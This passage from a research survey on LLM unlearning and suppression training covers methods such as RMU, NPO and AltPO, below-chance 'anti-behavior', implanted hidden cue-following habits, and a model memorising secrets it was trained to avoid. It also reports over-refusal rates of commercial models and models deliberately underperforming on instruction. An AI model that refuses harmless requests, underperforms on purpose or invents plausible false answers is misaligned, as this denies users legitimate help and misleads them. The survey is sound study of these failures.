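| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 1,592 |

RMU removed the knowledge but did not make the model any more likely to respond that it lacked that knowledge. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the model gave a made-up description. Refusal training alone left the knowledge largely intact. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the topic the model was meant to forget only from 71.1% to 70.7%. The model refused 15% of the open questions and kept to only about a third of those refusals.

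In ReVa, their own method, Gu and colleagues record the model's internal activations while it processes 20 questions that it cannot answer, such as how many neurons a particular stranger has. They then train the model so that its activations on forget-set text move toward the average of the recorded ones. This works only after RMU, or another method that scrambles the model's activations, has removed the knowledge. Without that step, the model refused fewer than 3% of questions. Even with it, the model refuses less often under persistent questioning. In a longer test, the refusal rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth.

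Some models that appeared to admit ignorance were choosing a letter regardless of the text beside it. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as option E to the multiple-choice questions, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained with NPO chose it 71.0% of the time. When they changed the text of option E to "I like the weather in California", the model chose it 71.1% of the time. The same change reduced how often the starting model chose option E from 12.1% to 2.4%.

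They then shuffled the order of the options for Zephyr-7B. The NPO model now chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected by chance. A model that always answered "E", regardless of which option was listed there, would also score 20% on both. Refusal training did little better, with 22.4% and 19.6%.

Gu and colleagues attribute the spurious choices to the model's predictions for the first token of its answer. After GA or NPO, almost all the probability is on a few tokens, sometimes rare or irrelevant ones. If the training has also lowered the probabilities of A to D, the model can choose E regardless of that option's text. This fits the squeezing effect, which concentrates probability on whichever token is already most likely. That token is not always E, though. The 8-billion-parameter model chose E less than 1% of the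 time with either text after GA with a retain term.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing for NPO. They claim that NPO's loss grows without limit as the unwanted answer becomes rare, but in their formula it falls to zero. *ReLearn* also reports nearly the reverse of their measurement, with GA spreading probability over random tokens. The two papers used different models and datasets, and both patterns may occur. The damage also varies in severity. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the NPO version of Zephyr-7B answered only 53 general questions correctly, whereas *CALIBURN*'s NPO run left general knowledge almost intact and removed hardly anything. Gu and colleagues used a ready-made NPO model from the internet, so its training settings may explain much of the difference.

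### Supplying plausible replacements

One way to control what the model says instead is to train it on alternative answers. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024), Mekala, Dorna and colleagues present a method called AltPO. The model itself first writes five plausible but false answers to each question in the forget set. For Montenegro, the false answers might name five other genres. The model is then trained using DPO, with the false answers as preferred and the original answer as rejected, plus ordinary prediction loss on the retain set.

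They also introduced forget utility, the share of answers about forgotten authors that GPT-4o mini judged sensible and consistent with the question. Invented answers can count toward this share. The results below are for Llama-2-7B on the 10% forget set of TOFU. The last row shows the results of training on the false answers without also training against the original answer.

| Method | Forget quality | Forget utility | Model utility |
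|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained reference | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| GA with a retain term | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| DPO toward refusals | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| False answers only | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Models trained with NPO pass forget quality, TOFU's test for forgetting, even though most of their answers make no sense. Forget quality is calculated from the probabilities of prewritten answers, not from what the model writes. Model utility doesn't detect the problem either, because it covers only topics the model wasn't trained to forget. The AltPO paper reports a forget utility of 0.52 for NPO, well below AltPO's.

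The false answers kept the model fluent but did not make it forget by themselves, so AltPO needed both parts. Replacing its DPO loss with a combination of ordinary prediction loss on the false answers and GA on the original answers also worked less well, with a forget quality of 0.14 and a forget utility of 0.49.

The number of false answers per question also mattered. With one, forget quality was 0.06 and the model gave its answers with an average probability of 0.87. With five, forget quality rose to 0.74 and the average probability fell to 0.78. With ten, both fell, to 0.25 and 0.65. Mekala and colleagues worry about misinformation and suggest filtering out low-confidence answers afterward. A false genre does no harm to a fictitious novelist, but the same method applied to a real person's private details could produce believable falsehoods about them. The method would also fail Gu and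 colleagues' standard of honesty.

### How much a model can learn from wrong answers

Negative examples can still be very informative. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on incorrect answers. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they subtracted each option's log-probability under the second copy from its log-probability under the first and chose the option with the largest difference.

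The untrained model scored 60%. Training on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66%, and subtracting the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added almost 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. The results were similar when the first copy had no training on correct answers.

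The most helpful wrong answers were near misses, such as "salt water" for a question asking which substance is a compound. Wrong answers borrowed from other science questions helped less. Even unrelated text helped a little, bringing accuracy to 70%. Training on correct answers had hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong answers, but the copy trained on wrong answers learned to distinguish these from correct answers that it had never seen in training. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model must already have had the knowledge, since a few hundred wrong answers could not have supplied it.

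Their method trains the second copy with ordinary prediction loss to make wrong answers more likely, and the subtraction happens only when the two copies score a fixed list of options, so no suppression loss is involved. Because the combined system cannot easily write text, the method does not address what a model outputs once its usual answer is gone. *ExPO* suggests that a downward push would help a model that does write its own answers only if the correct answer already has a high probability. A science question may meet that condition, but after unlearning, the most likely alternative may be a paraphrase of the fact that the model was supposed to forget.

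## Avoiding a behavior versus learning its opposite

Hamdan and Yuret found that training on wrong answers can make a model better at telling which answer is right. Suppression training might accidentally have the same effect. For example, a model trained hard against "historical fiction" could learn to treat it as the one genre that Carmen Montenegro does not write. Anyone who noticed the model avoiding that answer could then work out the fact it was trained to forget.

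Anti-behavior means doing the opposite of the suppressed behavior in a way that a never-trained reference would not. Suppose the reference guesses "historical fiction" for 30% of the novelists it knows nothing about. A model trained to forget the novelist Montenegro has forgotten correctly if it guesses "historical fiction" for Montenegro 30% of the time, but has overshot if it does so only 5% of the time. *FaLW* (2026), which studies unlearning in classifiers, calls this "over-forgetting" and defines it as giving the true answer a probability more than a set margin below the reference's.

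Overshooting on one answer is only over-suppression, since the model may have stopped using the phrase "historical fiction" for any author. It becomes anti-behavior when the model avoids whichever answer is true. Such a model would rule out fantasy for a forgotten fantasy author and romance for a forgotten romance author, even if someone reworded the question. When training targets a tendency, the opposite can also be a fault. For example, training against flattery can make a model too stubborn to accept a valid correction.

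### The four-option test

Multiple-choice questions make anti-behavior easier to measure. A model that knows nothing about a topic should score about 25% on four-option questions, and *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) treats a score near 25% as a sign of successful unlearning.

Suppose a model scores 5% on 100 such questions. Someone guessing at random would score that low about once in 8.5 million attempts. If nothing else explains the low score, the model must be distinguishing the right answers from the wrong ones in order to avoid them. When the wrong choices are evenly spread, a model that scores 5% provides about 0.21 bits of information per question about the right answer, about the same as a model that scores 50%. Identifying one option in four takes 2 bits.

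An observer who rejects the model's choice and guesses among the other three options would be right 32% of the time. Repeating the question can reveal more. If the model never picks the right option and chooses evenly among the other three, there is a 99.9% chance that every wrong option will come up at least once in 20 tries, with the options reshuffled each time, leaving only the right one. An observer who can see the model's probabilities could choose the option with the lowest. Overshoot can also reverse the signals that show whether a text was in the training data.

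The 2024 paper includes a check that would catch this. It trains a linear classifier to predict the right answer from the unlearned model's output logits, and the classifier should get no more than 25% right. If the right option always had the lowest logit, the classifier could learn that rule and score far higher.

### Low scores with other causes

A model can also score 5% because it refuses to answer. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, studied models that take images as well as text. They call it "anti-knowledge" when a model ranks the right answer last, and they count unlearning as successful only if the model ranks the right answer neither consistently first nor consistently last.

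They taught Qwen3-VL-8B about fictitious people and then trained it to forget some of them. Their method combines a loss like negative preference optimization (NPO) on the words that give the answer, a loss that teaches the model to say it doesn't know, and a retain term. The table shows scores on 120 questions about the forgotten people. The middle rows are controls in which the model kept its original weights.

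| Model | Score when free to refuse | Refusals | Score when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.7% | 0% | 64.2% |
| Told to reply "I don't know" | 0% | 100% | 43.3% |
| Steered toward refusal through its activations | 0% | 92.5% | 45.8% |
| After unlearning | 5.0% | 70% | 15.8% |

The unlearned model's 5% score comes largely from refusals, although it looks like anti-behavior. When the model had to choose an answer, it scored 15.8%, which is still below chance. Chen and colleagues then rotated the options so that each answer appeared once in every position. The average score rose to 27.7%, so the remaining shortfall came from the model's preference for certain positions. The right answer ranked last on 24% of the questions, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

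Position bias also explains the "I don't know" choices that Gu and colleagues saw after gradient ascent (GA) and NPO. It appears even in models that haven't undergone unlearning. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on questions with ten options. None fell significantly below the 10% expected by chance in any of four subjects. Llama-3-8B did score lower than usual, mainly because it answered E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions where the right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

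A model can also score below chance because it favors a particular wrong answer, without having learned to avoid the right one. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked how language models completed unfinished sentences over the course of ordinary training. In one example, Mary and John visit a store, and the sentence breaks off as John hands a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Early in training, a model with 160 million parameters preferred the right name on only 32% of such sentences, below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers traced part of the error to components that copied the repeated name.

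The 25% baseline can be wrong because some questions are guessable. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge. By its figures, always choosing the longest option would score about 43%. On TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that even the reference model often gave correct answers about authors it had never seen. A model that scores 25% where the reference scores 43% may already be avoiding correct answers. A sound test therefore forces a choice, shuffles the options and compares the result with the reference.

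### The argument from continued pressure

One might expect non-saturating losses to be especially likely to produce anti-behavior. The argument has three steps:

1. To avoid an output reliably, a model must represent it.
2. A push that continues after the output has become rare rewards sharper recognition of it.
3. Non-saturating losses therefore tend to build active avoidance.

A model plausibly has to represent a behavior to avoid it selectively. Cacioli also told the three models to pick the option least likely to be right. Two of them then scored between 2.4% and 12%, depending on the subject, and mostly fell below the 10% expected by chance. They could score below chance only by using what they knew about the answers. Dahiya and Blondin's study also supports this idea. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, one component lowers the repeated name's logit. When the model still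 got most of the sentences wrong, this component directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated name. As the errors disappeared, it attended to the name more and suppressed it more strongly.

This evidence is indirect, because Cacioli used instructions, while Dahiya and Blondin studied ordinary training. Avoidance that isn't selective doesn't require such a representation. For example, a model that has collapsed into gibberish or lost the phrase "historical fiction" altogether also never says it.

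Whether continued pressure rewards better recognition depends on the rest of the training. Under GA alone, the model can lower its loss by making "historical" unlikely everywhere, which requires no knowledge of Montenegro. But if training adds a retain term, and the retain set includes another author who does write historical fiction, the model has to keep the word likely for that author while making it unlikely for Montenegro. The better it separates the two cases, the further it can lower GA's loss without raising the retain loss. With a saturating loss, the model has little left to gain once the answer is rare.

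No experiment covered here measures recognition while varying only how long the push lasts. A blog post, *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, gives a small example of recognition surviving correction. The author trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, then corrected it in several ways. For each version, the author used a linear probe on the model's activations before it replied to predict whether the reply would be sycophantic. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe's accuracy was 0.853 for the sycophantic model, 0.877 after correction with direct preference optimization (DPO), and only 0.731 after correction with a form of reinforcement learning. The increase after DPO is small, DPO's push can fade, and a probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects.

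### Passing the chance level

Saturating losses can also push the probability of the right answer below chance, because they too are lowest when that probability is zero. This is another problem for the claim that non-saturating losses in particular build active avoidance.

Extending the earlier toy model from two tokens to four options shows how the two kinds of loss differ. The right option starts at 97% and the other three start at 1% each.

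| Fall in the right answer's probability | Steps under GA | Steps under unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| 97% to 25% | 270 | 57 |
| 25% to 5% | 16 | 130 |
| 5% to 1% | 13 | 610 |

Neither loss is designed to stop at 25%, which would require a target near the reference's level. GA passes 25% at nearly full speed, while unlikelihood training passes it slowly, giving a retain term or an early stop more chance to prevent an overshoot. The toy model also changes only the logits of a single question, so it can't show whether a network would learn to recognize right answers in general.

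Experiments with GA don't show a clear reversal. In the *CALIBURN* experiments, GA reduced both dangerous and general knowledge to the level of guessing, which is general damage and doesn't show that the model was avoiding right answers. Chen and colleagues give conflicting scores for GA on the same model and forget set, with 52.5% in one table and 22.5% implied by another. Neither is far below chance, and they report the ranking of right answers only for the starting model and their own method. Their result for that method isn't a clean test of a saturating loss. Without the loss that teaches refusals, the model still scored 58.3% when forced to choose, so the NPO-like loss and the retain term had removed little of the knowledge.

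Other results show only that GA can overshoot, which is a weaker finding. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) shows that, in logistic regression with correlated forget and retain sets, combining GA on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set can leave the model further from the never-trained reference than it was at the start. A model can be far from that reference without doing the opposite of the unwanted behavior. *UNO* (2025) comes closer to showing the opposite behavior, in an image generator trained on handwritten digits. It reports that after 49 steps of GA against the digit 1, the model "only remembers the complement of 1's". It presents this as catastrophic forgetting and does not test whether the generator still recognizes a 1.

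### Passwords the model learned only to avoid

*Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that a model can store what it is trained to avoid. Roger was concerned about adversarial training, in which developers penalize a model's worst failures. If one of those failures exploits a secret bug in the developers' code, the model might memorize the bug to avoid it, then use it in another context.

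Roger tested this with made-up passwords on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each password had 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26, so a model with no memory of a password should give each token a probability of 1 in 26, or 3.8%. This makes it unusually clear how a model never trained on the passwords would behave.

In the first phase, the model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". In the second, Roger used DPO to make 2,560 fixed passwords unlikely after "regular", pairing them with random ones as the preferred replies. Over the whole training, each fixed password appeared 60 times. The later half of the network stayed frozen during the second phase, which forced the model to store the passwords in its earlier layers. (One sentence in the paper says that the first half was frozen, but the description of the method and a figure caption both say the second.)

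In the third phase, Roger trained the model to produce 95% of the fixed passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing the DPO training after "regular". The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, only ever appeared as text to avoid. Roger tested whether "reverse" would make those more likely too.

At the best point in the third phase, the tokens of the held-out passwords were slightly more likely than chance, by 13% on average, which raises the probability of each token from about 3.8% to 4.3%. The effect appeared consistently across eight runs, with a reported *p*-value below 0.0003. New random passwords, measured the same way, stayed slightly below chance, so picking the best point does not explain the result. A 13% gain per token makes a whole password about seven times as likely as chance, but still far too unlikely for the model ever to write one out in practice.

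Roger sketches a simple circuit that could produce this effect. One part of the network stores the passwords and detects which token would come next in one. A second part lowers or raises that token's logit depending on the context. For example, it might subtract 3 from the logit after "regular" and add 3 after "reverse". Training on 95% of the passwords would teach the second part to switch signs, and the switch would then apply to all the stored passwords, including those the model had only learned to avoid. Roger did not look for this circuit in the trained model.

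The effect was also fragile. It occurred only in some Pythia models and only when the held-out passwords made up less than 25% of the total. It required the two different prefixes as well as the frozen layers, and it appeared as a temporary bump during the third phase. That phase also rewarded the model for recalling most of the passwords it had learned to avoid, which safety training would not normally do.

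The experiment supports the claim that reliable avoidance can require a stored representation, but it does not support singling out non-saturating losses. The preferred passwords were random and never repeated, so the model couldn't learn to favor any of them. The gap between preferred and rejected passwords could grow only as the rejected ones became less likely, so DPO's push fades much as NPO's does. At Roger's setting of *b* = 0.1, most of the push is gone once the gap reaches 22 nats. Spread evenly over 16 tokens, a gap of that size lowers each token's probability from 3.8% to about 1%. A loss with a fading push can therefore still make a secret much less likely than chance, and Roger warns that a user who can see the logits could look for abnormally low ones.

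No direct replication of Roger's experiment seems to have appeared. The closest later result is from *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), which fine-tuned a model on insecure code surrounded by warnings not to use it. The model then wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before training. However, it used ordinary prediction training, which makes the insecure code more likely regardless of the warnings, while Roger's training never raised the likelihood of the held-out passwords in this way.

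### Opposing a trait during training

If something opposes a trait while a model is learning it, the model may learn the trait more strongly to compensate. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this on three Qwen3.5 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, to find a direction associated with sycophancy. Adding this direction to a finished model's activations made its replies more sycophantic, and subtracting it made them less so.

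They then trained models on 1,000 sycophantic replies and 1,000 ordinary ones while adding or subtracting the same direction. They stopped adding or subtracting it before testing the models on 400 new prompts, and the effects reversed. In the largest model, adding the direction during training lowered the final sycophancy rate by 53.5 percentage points (a 62% reduction) compared with ordinary training on the same replies. Subtracting a modest amount left all three models more sycophantic than ordinary training did.

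Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. Let *a* be the amount of the trait that the weights supply, *a*₀ its starting value and *T* the amount that fits the training data. The injection adds β, so the model fits the data best when *a* + β equals *T*. If *w* is the strength of the pressure to fit the data and ρ is the resistance to changing the weights, training ends at

*a* = (*w*(*T* − β) + ρ*a*₀) / (*w* + ρ).

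Suppose *a*₀ = 0, *T* = 10, *w* = 3 and ρ = 1. Without an injection, the weights supply 7.5. With β = 4 they supply 4.5, because the injection supplies part of the trait. With β = −4 they supply 10.5, because they also have to offset the injection. When that negative injection is removed, the model shows slightly more of the trait than the training data required.

To check that the effect was specific to sycophancy, the researchers compared injections of equal size and opposite sign. Averaged over three small sizes, subtracting the direction left the models more sycophantic than adding it, by 36.8 percentage points in the smallest model, 6.5 in the middle one and 41.0 in the largest. Three random directions gave smaller differences in every model, though one reached 15 points in the largest. At larger sizes, random directions sometimes reduced sycophancy at least as much as the chosen one,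 and very large injections damaged the replies.

This supports the general idea that continued pressure can make a model learn something more strongly. An opposing injection makes the sycophantic reply less likely during training, so the push toward that reply stays larger for longer. But the loss here is ordinary prediction loss, whose push fades once the model fits the data, and the injection only delays that point. The training also moved the models toward a trait, while a suppression loss moves them away from one. An analogous test would train a model against flattery while adding the sycophancy direction, then remove the injection and check whether the model had become needlessly disagreeable.

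### Removing hidden objectives

A 2026 project compared five training methods for removing a known bad habit. The researchers first trained models of 3 to 20 billion parameters to choose the answer indicated by a cue in multiple-choice questions, whether or not it was right. The cue was a piece of grading code, a metadata tag containing an answer, or the opinion of a made-up authority. The models then chose the cued answer at least 98% of the time. The table shows how much each method reduced that rate.

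| Method | Mean reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 83% | 63–95% |
| Self-distillation | 16% | 0–70% |
| Reinforcement learning (two methods, GRPO and PPO) | 13% | 0–98% |
| DPO | 9% | 0–69% |

The project calls this ranking a "suppression hierarchy". Reinforcement learning often failed because every answer the model sampled followed the cue, so all the answers to a question got the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from. DPO failed in eight of nine conditions. The researchers attribute this to its push fading as the model shifts toward the uncued answer relative to its starting point, even if it still prefers the cued one. For example, if the cued answer starts 30 nats ahead, DPO with *b* = 0.1 has lost most of its push by the time the lead shrinks to 8 nats.

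That explanation is probably incomplete. DPO also failed when the researchers set *b* to 0.01, a setting at which its weight falls to 0.1 only after the gap has moved by 220 nats. The project also reports a DPO loss of −7.70 for its largest model, but the standard DPO loss cannot be negative, so those runs may have used a different formula.

The project's control runs allow a rough test for anti-behavior. If fine-tuning on correct answers had taught the models to avoid the cued answer, they would choose it less often than models that had never learned to follow the cue. The cleaned-up models chose it 34%, 26% and 29% of the time for the three cues, compared with 28%, 30% and 30% for models that had never learned the habit but had also received ordinary fine-tuning. These results show no sign of a reversal, as one would expect from a loss that trains the right answer directly and makes the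 cued answer less likely only because the two compete. However, the estimates have uncertainties of up to 14 percentage points.

Fine-tuning also had an advantage that developers may lack in practice. The researchers knew exactly what they had implanted, and they trained on the same kinds of questions and cues with the correct answers restored. None of the five methods was GA, so the project doesn't show whether a non-saturating objective would have pushed the models past the reference until they avoided the cued answer.

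## When good behavior is suppressed along with the bad

Training against a bad habit can also remove good behavior that resembles it, even with a saturating loss. Saturation limits how hard the loss pushes on the training examples, but how far the change spreads depends on what other inputs have in common with those examples. The model's behavior on other inputs may already have changed a great deal by the time the push fades.

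### Refusals of harmless requests

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests often makes it also refuse harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal.

A constructed example shows how a saturating loss can suppress good behavior along with the bad. Suppose only two features determine whether a model refuses: whether the request is harmful, and whether it contains a word like "kill". The logit for refusing is −4 plus a weight for each feature that is present. Both weights start at zero, so the model initially refuses 1.8% of all requests. Every training example pairs a refusal with a harmful request that contains such a word.

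Harm and the word always occur together in this data, so training raises both weights equally. When each reaches 5.45, the model refuses the training requests 99.9% of the time and the push has fallen from 0.98 to 0.001. But a harmless request with the same word now has a logit of 1.45, and the model refuses it 81% of the time. A non-saturating loss would keep raising both weights, and at 10 each, the model would refuse the harmless request 99.8% of the time. The loss determines how far the weights move, but the word gains weight only because it always occurs with harm in the data.

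Real models have far more features, but refusal may depend on only a few of them. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations mediates refusal. If so, anything that moves the activations along that direction will produce a refusal, whether it is a dangerous plan or only a frightening word. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites later evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, and that rewording a request can change whether a model refuses it even when the content stays the same. A model could therefore refuse a request that it represents as harmless. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the single-direction account is too simple, and this is probably right.

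*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces the measurement of over-refusal to XSTest, which has 250 handwritten safe prompts that look unsafe. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. The evaluation in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a language model to label each reply a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal.

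Searching replies for refusal phrases is an unreliable way to measure refusals. In Jordan's tests, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two judge models agreed on only 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. For Claude Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, the search found fewer refusals than the judges did, 7.0% compared with 11.5%.

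### Over-refusal in current models

XSTest is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes current models. In August 2026, Jordan sent prompts from ten public benchmarks to six commercial models. The table shows how often each model wrote a refusal to prompts that the benchmarks label harmless. FalseReject is a newer set, and OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult set of 1,319 prompts.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
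|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Models now handle the classic harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones well, but they handle newer ones less well. Developers may have trained on prompts like those in XSTest, but we can't tell from these results whether they did.

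The table leaves out requests that a provider's filter stopped before the model finished a reply. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the prompts and a filter blocked another 17.4%, so the filter caused about three quarters of these failures to answer. Changing the suppression loss would not affect the filter's blocks.

Alarming topics also don't explain most of the borderline refusals in current models. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model only sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 of them, the judges agreed that the model didn't refuse in any of four new tries. The models were apparently responding to the kind of output requested as well as the topic.

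Over-refusal can be much more common in specialist fields. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set applies the same task to an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a protein in the highest risk group, which includes toxins. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 already refused every request in the highest risk group, as did Opus 4.7. Grok 4.20 separated the groups better, refusing 3.0% of the requests about human proteins and 81.7% of those in the highest risk group.

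But these figures include refusals by provider filters. Nearly all of the Claude refusals had the same reason, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues think this fits a filter that uses a few standard refusals better than case-by-case reasoning by the model. The jump between versions may therefore have little to do with how Anthropic trained Opus 4.7.

Models can apparently refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most of them older, and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both measures, at 0.8% and 0.2%. One of Llama-3-8B's refusals was to a user who had written only that they were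 proud to be Jewish. But the OR-Bench paper had found that, among 32 models, safer ones refused more harmless requests, so the correlation may depend on which models researchers choose.

None of this directly tests whether the loss or the data causes over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal habits stay fairly stable within a model family, and they attribute this to the objectives used after pretraining. But models in a family may share training data as well as losses. Weidener and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mix of refusals in the training data strongly correlated with how models later behaved, which is some evidence that the data matters. The starting model matters too, as the contrast between Gu and colleagues' two refusal-trained models showed.

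### Resisting pressure and ignoring evidence

The evidence on sycophancy is better, because one experiment varied the loss and the data separately. A model should not abandon a correct answer just because a user objects, but it should abandon a wrong one when given good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviors in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

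The model first answered a question. If the answer was right, the user proposed a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, the model received a note supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion. Before any new training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure, averaged over four datasets, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after seeing the reference note. It corrected only 53.9% when the same note was presented as the user's opinion.

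Ma and colleagues then trained the models on examples of keeping a right answer under pressure, examples of accepting good evidence, or both. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone with direct preference optimization (DPO), which also makes rejected replies less likely. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset of true-or-false claims.

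| Training | Gives in to pressure | Corrects itself after a reference note | Corrects itself after the user's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pressure examples | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| DPO, both kinds | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Fine-tuning, pressure examples | −10.5 | −9.5 | −9.9 |
| Fine-tuning, both kinds | −5.1 | −2.8 | +1.5 |

The pressure examples never include a case in which changing the answer is right. A model can fit them by learning to keep its first answer, which also prevents it from correcting its mistakes.

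The losses were largest on the true-or-false dataset, but they were common overall. DPO on pressure examples reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, the model also became worse at using at least one of the two kinds of note. Ordinary fine-tuning had the same side effect in 9 of the 13 cases where it reduced yielding. These counts include very small declines.

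The similar counts suggest that the data matter more than the loss for whether the side effect occurs. Ordinary fine-tuning never directly lowers the probability of the reply that gives in, yet it caused the side effect about as often. The loss may still affect how severe the side effect is. In the table, DPO on pressure examples reduced yielding about three times as much as fine-tuning did, and reduced corrections about five times as much. Both losses push the model less as it fits the data, and the experiment didn't include gradient ascent (GA), so it can't show how much worse a non-saturating loss would be.

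Training on examples of both pressure and evidence helped Llama-3.1-8B a great deal. On the true-or-false claims, DPO kept four fifths of the reduction in yielding and no longer reduced corrections. But the joint set contained 875 examples about evidence and only 336 about pressure, so the training was also much longer. The same approach failed for Llama-3.2-3B, whose corrections after a reference note on the same dataset fell by 24.3 points with both kinds of example and by 18.1 with pressure examples alone. Joint training with DPO improved one measure and worsened another in 7 of the 16 combinations, although in one of these the decline was only half a point.

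One reason may be that giving in to pressure and accepting evidence use some of the same parts of the network. Ma and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they contributed to each behavior on one dataset. Of the top 50 for each, 32 to 45 were the same, depending on the model. The average activation changes that accompanied the two behaviors also pointed in similar directions. Some of this overlap may be an artifact, because the researchers measured both behaviors against a conversation with no follow-up message. Any follow-up message could produce some of the shared changes.

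### Prompts, steering and pruning

Sycophancy and useful correction are also linked without further training. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a suggested answer to factual questions and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct.

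Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. This comparison alone doesn't show that training against sycophancy made Opus 5 stubborn because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a model may instead be more confident in its first answers.

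The researchers therefore also changed the behavior of individual models. They told the models not to agree too readily with the user and, in two open-weight models, also steered the activations away from sycophancy. The instructions never mentioned textbooks or experts, but the models also followed those sources less. Across these interventions, the drop in following the user correlated with the drop in following the source at 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

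Next, they looked for weights that supported sycophantic answers and set 1,000 of them to zero, about one in ten million of the model's weights. On new questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to the user 37.5% of the time instead of 57.4%, with little change in its general abilities. Zeroing the same number of similar weights at random had no such effect.

The pruning also made the models less responsive to good corrections. The table shows how far a reliable source's claim shifted the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), of the answer it supported, where *p* is the probability of that answer.

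| Model | Correct claim, before | Correct claim, after | False claim, before | False claim, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.14 | 2.86 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.86 | 18.72 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

In Llama, the pruning reduced the effect of correct claims by 53% and that of false claims by 40%, so it suppressed useful updating more than harmful updating. In Qwen, it reduced the effect of correct claims by only 25%, compared with 36% for false ones.

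When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of them matched the sycophancy weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave matches of 85% and 70%, while a selection based on plain factual recall gave about 1%. The two behaviors therefore share some weights, but many are separate.

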